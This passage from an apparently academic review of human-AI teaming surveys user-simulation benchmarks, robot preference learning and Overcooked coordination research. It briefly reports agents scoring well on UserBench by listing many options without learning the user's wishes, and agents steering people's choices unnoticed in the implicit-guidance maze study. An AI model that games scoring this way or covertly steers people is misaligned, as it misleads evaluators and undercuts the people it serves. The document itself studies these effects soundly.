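The trial-and-error models were much too fast and predicted people badly. The pure imitators predicted people best, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. The researchers also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others. Imitation with planning generally produced the best assistants, and the trial-and-error models produced the worst. As in Milli and Dragan's tile experiment, the model that predicted behaviour best was not the most useful one. The result is also a reason for caution about the Boltzmann formula, on which much of the theory relies.

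The test compared the final AssistanceZero assistant, trained with the planning imitator, with two others modelled on common AI products. One predicted the human's next action and took it when confident, much as the coding tool GitHub Copilot completes a line of code. The other also learned to imitate the experienced human assistant. With the planning imitator as the human, the AssistanceZero assistant reduced the human's changes from 245 to 179, while each of the others reduced them by only four or five. The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero, because its assistant had trained with the same simulated human used in the test.

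A harder test used sixteen real people. Each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the better-trained rival, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. They needed significantly fewer changes with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the rival and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

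So an agent can learn to infer complicated goals in simulation and then help people it has never met. But the study made the inference easier by giving participants a complete blueprint that never changed, whereas someone designing their own house might decide on the roof after seeing the walls.

### A human who has to guess what the robot believes

None of these simulated humans explicitly tracks what the assistant has worked out. Those in teaching models do, but they can usually read the robot's belief directly, whereas a real person sees only what the robot does. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead have the simulated human estimate the robot's belief from its actions.

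The simulated human estimates the robot's belief with a particle filter, which represents uncertainty as a set of guesses. Each of the 100 guesses is a complete belief that the robot might hold, such as "probably soup, possibly stew". After every round, the human updates each guess as the robot would update its own belief, then gives more weight to guesses that fit the robot's next action. If the robot fetches a carrot, a guess that would have sent it for an onion loses weight. The human then draws a new set of 100 guesses in proportion to the weights, which tends to remove the poor ones. The human uses the result to choose actions that will move the robot's belief in the right direction, with some Boltzmann noise.

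The change applies only to the human's side. When the robot interprets the human's actions, it still assumes that the human knows what the robot believes. Li, Shi and colleagues justify this simplification by arguing that the human's estimate and the robot's belief will eventually match.

The method was tested in a simulated kitchen, where the human and robot choose ingredients for a dish that only the human knows, and on a grid where the human's preferences determine which places are worth visiting. The robot estimated those preferences more accurately than it did with three earlier methods. In the larger kitchens, with eight or ten recipes, the pair also earned the highest rewards. However, when the method being tested computed joint values, the simulated human used them to choose its actions. Part of the advantage may therefore come from better teaching by the human rather than better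 learning by the robot.

A second experiment in the kitchen varied the human's consistency, which was set by a Boltzmann coefficient. The human's estimate of the robot's belief settled after about 80 rounds with a coefficient of 10, 140 with 5 and 260 with 1, but never settled with 0.5. However, the robot learned the true preference better from the human with a coefficient of 5 than from the one with 10. To teach the robot well, the human evidently has to know what it believes and also act in ways that distinguish the true goal from its rivals. These are many rounds for a real team (the soldier's mission has only forty houses). No real people took part, so it is also unclear whether anyone tracks a robot's beliefs in this way.

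### Language-model agents and unstated preferences

Researchers who test language-model agents usually have a second language model play the user, with private instructions about what the user wants and when to reveal it. In *UserBench*, by Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), the agent plans a trip for a user with several hidden preferences, drawn from a set of 82. The user only hints at these preferences. For example, a user who wants a direct flight mentions a packed schedule and a wish to spend little time in transit. The user gives a hint when the agent asks about the right topic, or unprompted after several turns without progress.

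The agent then chooses flights, hotels and other parts of the trip. Each choice scores 1 if it is the cheapest suitable option, 0.8 if it is suitable but not the cheapest, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, averaged 0.33 when it could name one option for each part of the trip. It averaged 0.71 when it could name several and only the best one counted, although it had uncovered only 15% of the user's preferences. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered 42% under the same rules but scored 0.61. An agent can therefore do well on such a test by naming many options instead of finding out what the user wants.

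*ACCORD* (2026) reuses these travel tasks and adds online shopping. It criticizes UserBench and similar environments, including Collaborative Gym, for treating preferences as fixed and mostly discoverable by asking the right question. *ACCORD* covers four kinds of preference. The scores below, out of 1, are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested.

| Preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
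|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld until the agent asks | Shoe size | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible, with partial credit if unmet | Powder that is preferably non-GMO | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible, so the user needs a second choice | A colour that is out of stock | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered when the agent mentions a feature | Carbon-fibre plates in running shoes | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The agent satisfied every preference in only 26% of the shopping tasks and 21% of the travel tasks. Triggered preferences are the closest these benchmarks come to Jo and colleagues' point that people form goals as they go. Asking what the user wants doesn't help here, so the agent has to show them things they might not know about. Even so, the designers wrote each triggered preference in advance, and a real shopper's reaction to carbon-fibre plates is less predictable. (The shopping tasks also contain only about 35 such preferences,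 so that score is rough.)

### When agents ask and when they guess

More recent models still ask users too few questions. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, gave agents 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone and a record of 3,051 things its fictional owner had done. Each detail missing from a request is either in the record or known only to the simulated user. If the owner says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in past reservations but has to ask about the time and the number of guests. The agent succeeds at a task only if it gets every action and detail right.

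| Model | Tasks fully correct | Correct details: in the record | Correct details: known only to the user | Needed details the agent asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 76% | 51% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 74% | 42% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 69% | 40% | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 73% | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 32% | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 68% | 21% | 11% |
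| Qwen 3.8-27B | 26% | 62% | 29% | 21% |

The agents mostly failed to find out details that only the user could tell them. Carrying out the tasks was a smaller obstacle, as Claude Opus 5 completed 92% of the required actions. Kimi K3 asked for 16% of the details only the user knew but got 39% right, which suggests that it guessed many of them. The designers had tried to prevent lucky guesses by choosing answers that differed from the app's default settings. This makes the test stricter than ordinary life, where people often want the default.

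Ning and colleagues found two ways agents fail to ask the user. Sometimes an agent notices that a detail is missing and guesses anyway. Qwen 3.8-27B often considered asking in its written reasoning and then decided not to. In other cases the agent never notices a decision to make. One agent, told to book a round trip but given no dates, left the app's pre-filled dates in place. Agents asked 2.3 times as often when the user's preferred option was unavailable, so a visible obstacle prompts questions more reliably than a gap in the instructions.

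Knowing more about the user can make an agent less likely to ask for details it needs. With the user's full record instead of none, Qwen 3.8-27B asked fewer unnecessary questions, but it also asked for only 21% of the details it needed from the user, down from 34%.

An obvious remedy is to tell agents to ask for missing details. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to look for gaps and question the user before starting, it asked for 85% of the needed details, up from 26%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 54%. More than half of its requests were now unnecessary, but it sent only about one extra message per task, which seems worthwhile to get a booking right.

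In *ACCORD*, a prompt that made agents declare any uncertainty before each step was less successful. The stronger models' results barely changed, while Llama 3.1 asked so many questions that it finished only 23% of its travel tasks, down from 96%. The two results are compatible because a separate round of questions forces the agent to look for gaps, whereas *ACCORD*'s prompt relies on the agent to notice its own uncertainty. An opening round of questions would also come too early for many of *ACCORD*'s preferences, which come up only once the search is under way.

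*Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) presents a benchmark for whether agents ask about preferences they can reuse in later tasks. The paper warns that an agent optimised to ask such questions could become intrusive and keep information longer than the user expects.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

The best evidence comes from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent must get information from a customer and apply the company's rules. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, most of which made its job easier.

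The simulated customers were more polite than real people and gave more information at once. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and brief in 1%, compared with 15% and 29% for people. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address and order number, where a person would say only that they need help with a return. This matters especially for research on implicit goals, because the agent is told part of what it is supposed to find out.

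A simulated user may reveal information even when explicitly instructed to hold it back. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept the agent fixed and tried seven simulated users on 375 tasks. The average score ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 depending on the simulator. Simulators broke their instructions in 24% of the successful conversations, most often by revealing information before the agent asked. This hardly affected the scores, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call. A benchmark can therefore report the same success for an agent that did less work. In a check of *iPrefBench*'s simulated user, however, 97% of the answers were accurate and volunteered nothing extra.

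Tests with simulated users can also understate an agent's success on some tasks and overstate it on others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 shopping tasks, spread evenly from those an agent always failed with a simulated customer to those it always completed. Its average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%, close to the 45% it achieved with people in the United States. But the gaps were larger on some groups of tasks. On tasks the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with people 31% of the time, and on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded with people 39% of the time. Part of the first gap is probably chance, since tasks picked for five failures in a row should go somewhat better on any repeat. Chance is less likely to explain the second gap.

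The agent also served some people worse than others. It succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulation was also less accurate for AAVE speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points. Differences between participants in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were not statistically significant.

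These studies also cast doubt on the exact scoring that makes simulation attractive. τ-bench checks whether the company's database ends in the right state. Zhou and colleagues asked the people who had played the customers whether the agent had succeeded. They said yes in 71% of the conversations the benchmark had scored as failures, and no or only partly in 33% of those it had scored as successes. Some of the disagreement may come from faults in the benchmark, and the participants were acting out someone else's request. Still, a goal that an experimenter can score precisely may leave out much of what satisfies a customer.

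### Building better simulated users

More capable language models don't reliably simulate users more realistically, so some researchers train specialised models on real conversations. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that agents do worse with these simulated users, and attributes this to weaknesses in the agents that overly cooperative simulators hide. Zhou and colleagues also saw lower success with four specialised models, but they attribute it to the models' difficulty in following a complicated role. For example, one model sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Their explanation is more convincing for these tasks, because the specialised models resembled people less than most of the general ones did.

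Specialised models can nevertheless be better for training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, whose aims it couldn't see, and asked 283 people to compare the assistants. The assistant trained with a role-playing language model was no better than the untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons. The one trained with a model of real users' messages won 58%. In a separate automated test, a larger role-playing model didn't help, but a larger model of real users did. The advantage of training with the model of real users was greatest in open-ended work such as creative writing, with no clear difference in mathematics or coding.

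The building game supports the same conclusion, since its most useful simulated humans also started from recordings of people. Eighteen sessions were enough there, whereas Suh and colleagues used a very large collection of chats. In both studies, the recordings came from the same kind of activity as the final test. The specialised models in the customer-service study were trained on other kinds of conversation, which may be why they did so poorly.

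## Laboratory experiments: people working with agents that learn their priorities

Unlike simulations, experiments with people can test whether an agent can learn from the feedback people actually give, and how people react to an agent that is learning about them. The main experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used purpose-built games with small statistical models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 extend some of the results, though one has conflicting results on team performance.

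### The scout game

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which a person commanded three robot scouts that had to cross an unknown map of 20 × 20 tiles. On the way, the scouts could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore tiles or collect resources. Only the commander knew how much each of these four goals mattered, as percentages that added up to 100. The commander couldn't steer the scouts or tell them the percentages, only accept or reject their proposals.

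In each round, every scout proposed one route. If the commander accepted it, the scout followed it as far as it could. If the commander rejected it, the scout made a new plan from its updated estimate of the commander's priorities and carried that out without asking again. If the scouts had kept proposing routes until the commander accepted one, the commander could have steered them directly.

The scouts used the Boltzmann formula to interpret each reply as a choice between plans that included the proposed route and plans that didn't, scored by the commander's weights on the four goals. They then shifted their estimate of those weights towards values that would have made the reply more likely, and shifted it further if the reply was unexpected. If they gave a proposal a 90% chance of acceptance, a rejection moved the estimate nine times as far as an acceptance. The scouts always proposed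 what looked best under their current estimate, so rejections would usually have been less expected and changed the estimate more.

The scouts could have learned faster by proposing the routes they were least sure about. Yuan and colleagues decided against this because a team that keeps proposing doubtful routes looks unreliable. Proposing the current best plan also shows the commander what the scouts believe so far. If none of the three routes goes near a suspicious device, the commander can tell that the scouts give devices too little weight.

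The scouts also assumed that the commander was pedagogic, choosing replies partly to teach them. Each reply consisted of three yes-or-no answers, so there were eight possible replies. The scouts calculated the estimate each one would have produced, and inferred that the true weights were probably closer to the estimate from the actual reply than to the other seven. The experiment can't show whether this step helped, because the scouts used it with every participant.

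The 135 participants were students, split into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposed routes. The second also got a brief explanation of each route's benefits, for example that it was among the top 1% for saving time. The third got a full explanation, which also covered each route's drawbacks and how the scouts' estimate of the weights had changed.

| | No explanation | Brief | Full |
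|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the scouts' final ranking of the goals and the true one | about 0.2 | about 0.4 | about 0.5 |
| Did commanders get better at judging the scouts' weights? | No | Yes | Yes, and they were the most accurate |
| Average playing time in minutes | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The figures in the first row are Kendall rank correlations. If no goals are tied, 0.2 means that the scouts ordered 60% of the pairs of goals correctly, and 0.5 means 75%. Guessing would get 50%. Even the best result is therefore modest, and it covers only the order of the goals, not the size of the weights.

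All the scouts learned in the same way, so the explanations can only have helped by changing how people replied. The difference between the groups appeared within the first quarter of the game and lasted to the end. How well the scouts learned did not differ significantly between the brief and full explanations.

Every two proposals, participants also had to estimate the weights the scouts were currently using. People who saw no explanations were no better at this after about 15 rounds of watching and correcting the scouts than they were at the start. This result counts against any method that relies on people to notice from an agent's behaviour that it has misunderstood them.

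The full explanations gave people a better understanding of the scouts but didn't make them better teachers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that participants may have had no attention left for the extra detail. Another possible reason is that a rough understanding is enough to find the best of only eight replies. The full explanations also made the game about ten minutes longer, so brief ones seem better if the only aim is to teach the scouts.

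Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so participants had little reason to distrust them, with or without explanations.

Two features of the study limit its conclusions. Participants saw their assigned weights on the screen throughout, so the scouts recovered priorities that people were deliberately trying to convey. That is easier than discovering priorities a person has never put into numbers. The researchers also excluded 32 of the 167 people who had passed the training test, 19 for failing attention checks and 13 as statistical outliers. Seven of the outliers were from the full-explanation group. The researchers left it to future work to test whether better alignment improved the team's results.

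### Telling people what the agent is unsure of

Two studies from 2026 support the finding that explanations help people teach. In the coffee-cup study by Merker and colleagues, which had 12 participants, new demonstrations improved the learned reward function only when the robot had named the feature it was unsure about. The gain was 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards in the test. The reward function got slightly worse when the robot had acted out what it had learned so far (by 0.016) or had only asked for more demonstrations (by 0.018).

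The changes were small, though the difference between naming the feature and the other two methods was statistically significant. Like the commanders in the scout game, people learned little from watching the robot act. Part of the gain came from the learning algorithm, which gave the new demonstrations more weight on the named feature. This weighting relied on the assumption that people had attended to that feature, which was reasonable only because the robot had just asked them to.

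In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with a simpler task, in which people watch two movements and pick the better one. The robot keeps its estimates for features that people taught consistently, discards them for features people seem to have neglected, and assumes that features with no bearing on the task have weights near zero. It then asks for the comparison it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, which will usually be about a neglected feature.

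Twelve participants answered ten questions in each of two tasks, with and without this sorting, and with and without a sentence naming the neglected feature. The sorting and the sentence each significantly improved the reward function, and each helped more when combined with the other. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload, but participants didn't significantly prefer the versions that included it. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help.

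Simulations in the same paper show that this complaint has a practical side. When simulated people attended only to the named feature and just one feature had been neglected, the learned reward function improved over the first few questions and then got worse, because their answers contained no information about how to trade that feature off against the rest. Priorities are trade-offs, so an agent needs this information to learn them. For example, asking the soldier only about health can't reveal how much delay they would accept to avoid an injury. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but have not yet tested this with people.

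In both studies, participants knew all the task's objectives in advance, and the robot always named the right feature. A robot that named the wrong feature would draw people's attention away from what it needed to learn.

People could also give feedback without having to answer anything. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a learning algorithm used feedback from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Robots trained this way succeeded more often than robots trained with sparse rewards, which arrive only occasionally, and moved in ways closer to what users preferred. They often performed nearly as well as robots trained with a much more detailed reward. With this method, the commander wouldn't have to judge every proposal. But a signal that something is wrong, like a rejection, probably doesn't identify the priority behind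 it.

### The reconnaissance mission

Three publications from 2023 and 2024 report on the search task with the soldier and the armoured robot, in which participants used their own priorities instead of assigned ones. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested 12 engineering students. Bhat and Shi then reported one experiment with 30 people and another with 24, and the chapter by Bhat and colleagues describes the same 24 people and a set of simulations. The first 12 are probably among the 24, since the design was the same and the researchers were still collecting data. The publications are therefore not three independent confirmations.

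The agent tracks the soldier's trust as a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which roughly count good and bad experiences, and the expected trust is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Advice that served the soldier well adds a fixed amount to $\alpha$, and advice that didn't adds a different fixed amount to $\beta$. Both amounts vary from person to person. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both start at 5, and for one soldier a success adds 1 to $\alpha$ and a failure adds 2 to $\beta$. A first success raises expected trust from 0.50 to 0.55, while a first failure instead lowers it to 0.42.

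The agent also has to account for a soldier following advice out of trust. If $t$ is the soldier's trust and $p$ is the probability that they would have chosen the recommended action without advice, they follow the advice with probability $t + (1-t)p$ and go against it with probability $(1-t)(1-p)$.

Suppose the agent assigns equal probability to the soldier's weight on health being 0.3 or 0.7. Suppose also that trust is 0.5, the chance of a gunman is 50%, an injury and a delay each carry a penalty of 10, and the coefficient in the Boltzmann formula is 1. The agent advises the soldier to go in without the armoured robot.

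| | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from waiting for the armoured robot | 7 | 3 |
| Average loss from going straight in | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Chance of going straight in without advice ($p$) | 0.996 | 0.378 |
| Chance of following the advice | 0.998 | 0.689 |
| Chance of taking the armoured robot anyway | 0.002 | 0.311 |

If the soldier takes the armoured robot anyway, Bayes' rule raises the probability the agent assigns to the weight of 0.7 from 0.5 to $0.311/(0.311 + 0.002)$, or about 0.99. If the soldier follows the advice, the probability falls only to $0.689/(0.689 + 0.998)$, or about 0.41, because a cautious soldier might also have followed it out of trust. Without any advice, the same choice would have lowered the probability to 0.27. With trust at 0.9, following the advice would lower it only to 0.48, so the agent would learn almost nothing.

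The agent estimates the weight as the average of its belief. In this example, the estimate starts at 0.50, then rises to 0.70 if the soldier refuses the advice or falls to 0.46 if the soldier follows it.

### Does it help to adopt the soldier's priorities?

The experiments compared three strategies:

- The non-learner assumes that the soldier has the same priorities as the agent.
- The non-adaptive learner estimates the soldier's priorities and uses them to predict trust and choices, but still bases its advice on its own fixed priorities.
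- The adaptive learner adopts the estimated priorities as its own.

Each participant completed three missions of forty houses, one with each strategy, without knowing which was which. In the 24-person experiment, the agent started with no information about people's preferences, so it treated every weight as equally likely. In the 30-person experiment, it started with an informed prior, which the researchers had estimated from earlier participants and which leaned towards protecting health. Each cell in the table gives the averages for the non-learner, the non-adaptive learner and the adaptive learner, in that order.

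| | No prior information (24 people) | Good prior (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 / 0.45 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Trust after the last house (0 to 1) | 0.33 / 0.35 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Times the soldier followed the advice (out of 40) | 28.2 / 28.7 / 35.6 | 36.0 / 35.3 / 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the agent (1 to 7) | 2.2 / 2.4 / 3.6 | 4.3 / 4.1 / 3.7 |
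| Workload | 38 / 40 / 31 | 37 / 34 / 39 |
| Team performance | 45.9 / 49.1 / 51.6 | 61.5 / 60.3 / 55.8 |

Without prior information, the adaptive learner did significantly better on every measure except team performance. With a good prior, the only significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that its small adjustments made it look unpredictable.

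That drawback may fade with longer use. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people repeatedly worked with a software agent that helped them plan and carry out tasks. Their average comfort with letting it plan rose from about 5 to about 6.5 out of 7, which they attributed to its behaviour becoming more predictable and easier to understand.

The advantage in the 24-person experiment depends partly on how bad the other two agents' advice was. With every weight equally likely, their fixed weight on health would have been 0.5. If a delay and an injury are penalized equally, as they were in the simulations, an agent with this weight recommends going straight in unless a gunman is certain to be there. There were gunmen in 23 of the 40 houses. The penalties in the experiment may have been different, but some of the gap in trust probably arose only because people distrust reckless advice.

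Most of the benefit here seems to come from starting with a reasonable guess about the average person's priorities. Average trust was 0.73 for the non-learner with a good prior and 0.65 for the adaptive learner that started without one, though the comparison is rough because different participants worked with each agent. All the participants were students at one university, so the average suited most of them. Bhat and Shi expect personal adaptation to matter more in a more varied population, or in tasks where people are more evenly divided between the two objectives.

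Team performance combined the health and time remaining, weighted by the priorities each participant marked on a slider. By this measure, people did not do measurably better with the adaptive learner. Bhat and colleagues explain that the interface usually showed enough for people to decide without the agent, and that people acted much the same with all three agents. An experiment of this size could also have missed a moderate improvement. Either way, the mission is a poor test of whether alignment helps a team that depends on its agent.

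An experiment in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) did find an effect on performance. When the robot had an incorrect model of whether its partner was risk-seeking or risk-averse, the team earned less reward and completed fewer tasks than when the model was correct, both in simulation and with people. The results of the two experiments may differ because this robot acted for itself, whereas the soldier could overrule bad advice. The paper also concludes that the wrong model damages trust, based partly on the drop in performance.

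### Why misalignment costs more trust in a dangerous town

In the simulations by Bhat and colleagues, an agent with the wrong priorities lost the soldier's trust only when the town was dangerous, because the simulated soldier judges advice by how it turned out. For example, if an agent always recommends going straight in, that advice is right even by a cautious soldier's priorities whenever the house turns out to be empty. The soldier will therefore approve of 70% of the advice if 30% of the houses contain gunmen, but only 30% of it if 70% do.

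The same rule explains why trust was generally low when the soldier and the agent were both extremely cautious, even though their priorities matched. Such an agent recommends waiting almost everywhere, and the wait looks like a waste of time at every empty house. The advice may be right on average and still disappoint the soldier most of the time. Bhat and colleagues conclude that full alignment may not be the best policy with very risk-averse people.

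The simulations also compared an adaptive agent with one whose weight on health stayed at 0.5. Soldiers whose own weight was below 0.5 trusted the two agents about equally, because both recommended going straight in, which the soldiers wanted to do. Adapting made a difference only with more cautious soldiers, and the difference grew as the town became more dangerous.

These results follow from the assumed trust rule, so they are predictions about people rather than findings. The 24-person experiment, in which 57.5% of the houses contained gunmen, fits the prediction for dangerous towns. Nobody repeated it in a safe town, so the prediction for safe towns remains untested. The suggestion that very cautious people would trust a slightly bolder agent more is also untested.

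### Guiding people without telling them

An agent can influence its teammate as well as learn from them. *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2021) describes an experiment in which a person and an agent chase two moving targets through a maze. They can't turn back, and they can catch a target only by closing in on it from both sides, so they have to settle on the same one early. In some mazes, the nearer target can escape down a side path before the agent gets there. The agent can quickly work out when this will happen, but most people can't.

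The experiment compared three agents, which differed in what they assumed about the person:

- The supportive agent assumes that the person has picked a target and won't change it. It infers which one from the person's moves and helps to catch it.
- The explicit guidance agent works out the best target and shows it to the person.
- The implicit guidance agent shows nothing. It assumes that the person will watch its movements, infer which target it is after, and may switch to that one.

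The third agent needs movements that people can interpret. Each maze gave the agent three ways to set off. The middle one was the shortest way to both targets, so people couldn't infer the agent's target from it. The others were detours, each of which made sense for only one target. In the agent's model, people interpret its moves using the Boltzmann formula, with a penalty of 1 per step and a coefficient of 5. If a detour adds one step on the way to the upper target and three on the way to the lower one, an agent heading for the upper target is $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as likely to take it as an agent heading for the lower one. A short detour therefore makes the agent's target very clear, at least to someone who reasons as the model assumes.

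The researchers recruited 100 adults in Japan and excluded three who failed simple check tasks. Each person played five mazes with each agent. Participants caught the best target least often with the supportive agent, with no significant difference between the two kinds of guidance. They felt they had more of the initiative with implicit than with explicit guidance, although only one survey question measured this.

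Part of the appeal of implicit guidance may be that people don't notice it. Participants found it no easier to tell which target the agent was after when it guided them than when it only supported them, even if the guiding agent displayed its choice. Nakahashi and Yamada suggest that people didn't see the guidance as the agent's intention. If so, participants who reported more initiative may just have been less aware of the agent's influence, since implicit guidance changed their choices about as effectively as explicit guidance did. That is harmless in a game where both sides want to catch something, but it would be more troubling if the agent's priorities differed from the person's.

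A robot can also move in ways that show its guess about what the person wants. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people steer a robot arm towards one of two boxes only 8 cm apart, and the arm's help is meant to reveal which box it has inferred they chose. This gives people a chance to correct a wrong guess, whereas implicit guidance is designed to change the person's mind.

### When a teammate's priorities harm the team

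Bhat and colleagues question the usual assumption in alignment research that a team benefits when the agent adopts its human teammate's priorities. They argue that this is clearly good for the person in isolation, but that those priorities may not be the best ones for the task.

The search task can't settle this because it scores performance by each participant's own priorities, so adopting the soldier's weight counts as a mistake only if the estimate is wrong. We need another standard to say that the soldier's priorities harm the team, and the mission's time limit could be one. Waiting for the armoured robot at all forty houses would take 10 of the 25 minutes, so a soldier who refuses every risk might leave part of the town unsearched. In other cases, the standard comes from the same person. Bhat and Shi mention a rehabilitation robot that has to balance a patient's tolerance for pain against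 their long-term health.

Several results suggest that an agent shouldn't simply follow its teammate. The supportive agent in the maze did worst because it helped people chase the wrong target. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024), teams performed best when the robot took control and worst when it gave no help. Bhat and Shi also cite simulations in which a robot served an irrational person better by acting on its estimate of what they wanted than by obeying their orders. But in all these cases the agent overruled a plan or an order. People in the maze wanted to catch a target, and the agent helped them do that by steering them away from a bad choice. These results don't show that an agent may replace the soldier's view of how much an injury matters.

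Taking over also has drawbacks. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found, with 24 participants, that people felt less in control the more the robot pursued the goal by itself, and that this had to be balanced against how well they did the task. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people preferred agents that let them contribute, and an agent's performance did not significantly affect their preferences.

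Performance and control don't always conflict, though. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, people paired with a considerate agent did as well as people paired with one that maximised performance, and sometimes better. Implicit guidance also improved results without making people feel controlled, although that may be because they didn't notice the guidance.

None of these experiments tested an agent that has learned its teammate's priorities and departs from them for a good reason. The non-adaptive learner in the search task came closest. It estimated the soldier's priorities but acted on its own, and it earned an average trust of only 0.45. However, its priorities were a default setting and not better for the mission. People might react differently to an agent that took more risks than they would because time was running out.

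Bhat and colleagues propose looking for a middle ground between full alignment and none. Suppose the soldier gives health a weight of 0.95, but finishing on time requires a weight of 0.65. If injury and delay have equal costs, the soldier would want to wait wherever the threat is above 5%, while finishing on time would require waiting only where it is above 54%. An agent that used the average weight, 0.80, would recommend waiting above 25%.

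If the agent compromised silently, the soldier would see only advice that keeps ignoring their priorities. In the scout game, people who got no explanations never worked out which weights the scouts were using, so the soldier probably couldn't tell a deliberate compromise from a misunderstanding. It would be better for the agent to say that it would normally recommend waiting at this house, but that the team will miss its deadline if it waits. The soldier can then decide whether meeting the deadline is worth the risk, and can correct the agent if the deadline has changed.

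## Transfer tests: new teammates, new tasks and larger teams

An agent that has learned one soldier's priorities may next have to work with another soldier, or on another mission. Four kinds of change could break a method or a trained agent:

- A new person takes over but has the same goal. Another soldier joins the agent and weighs health against time as the first one did.
- The goal changes. The soldier now has to find a missing child, or has come to care much more about injuries than before.
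- The task or environment changes. The team moves to a different town, or from searching houses to clearing a road.
- The team grows or shrinks. A second soldier joins, and the agent has to fit in with two people.

New teammates usually bring new priorities, so in practice teammates and tasks tend to change together. Experimenters mostly separate the two changes by keeping the goal fixed and changing only the teammate.

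### Overcooked and private conventions

Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner never met in training, without practicing together first. Researchers usually study it in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two chefs share a small kitchen on a grid. The chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and carry the soup to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. The kitchens, called layouts, require different kinds of cooperation. In Coordination Ring, for example, the chefs walk around a narrow loop and easily block each other. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use the game to study zero-shot coordination, almost all of which change only the partner, not the kitchen.

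The simplest way to train an agent is self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. In Coordination Ring, the pair might learn to go round clockwise. Anticlockwise would work just as well, but the agent never meets a partner that goes that way, so it never learns to give way. When Zhang and colleagues compared agents that had trained separately, some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Each had learned a private convention, which works only with partners that share it.

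Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, measured how much such conventions lower scores when agents play with teammates they didn't train with. They also used a task in which four agents start in the middle of a grid and each has to reach a different one of four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals, all equally good. The table gives average scores when agents played with copies of themselves and with agents trained separately by the same method.

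| Training method | Four goals: copies | Four goals: strangers | Coordination Ring: copies | Coordination Ring: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 990 | 77 | 287 | 41 |
| Fictitious co-play | 987 | 236 | 159 | 166 |
| State blocking | 982 | 957 | 333 | 316 |

### Practising with varied partners

The usual remedy is to train the agent with a population of different partners. If $S(a, b)$ is the average score of an agent $a$ with a partner $b$, and the population consists of $N$ partners $b_1, \dots, b_N$, training looks for the agent with the best average:

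$$\max_a\ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} S(a, b_i)$$

Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a population of several self-play agents and earlier versions of each, saved during training, which stand in for less skilled players. In Coordination Ring, this quadrupled the agent's score with unfamiliar partners but nearly halved its score with copies of itself. It helped much less in the four-goal task, presumably because the population covered too few of the possible conventions.

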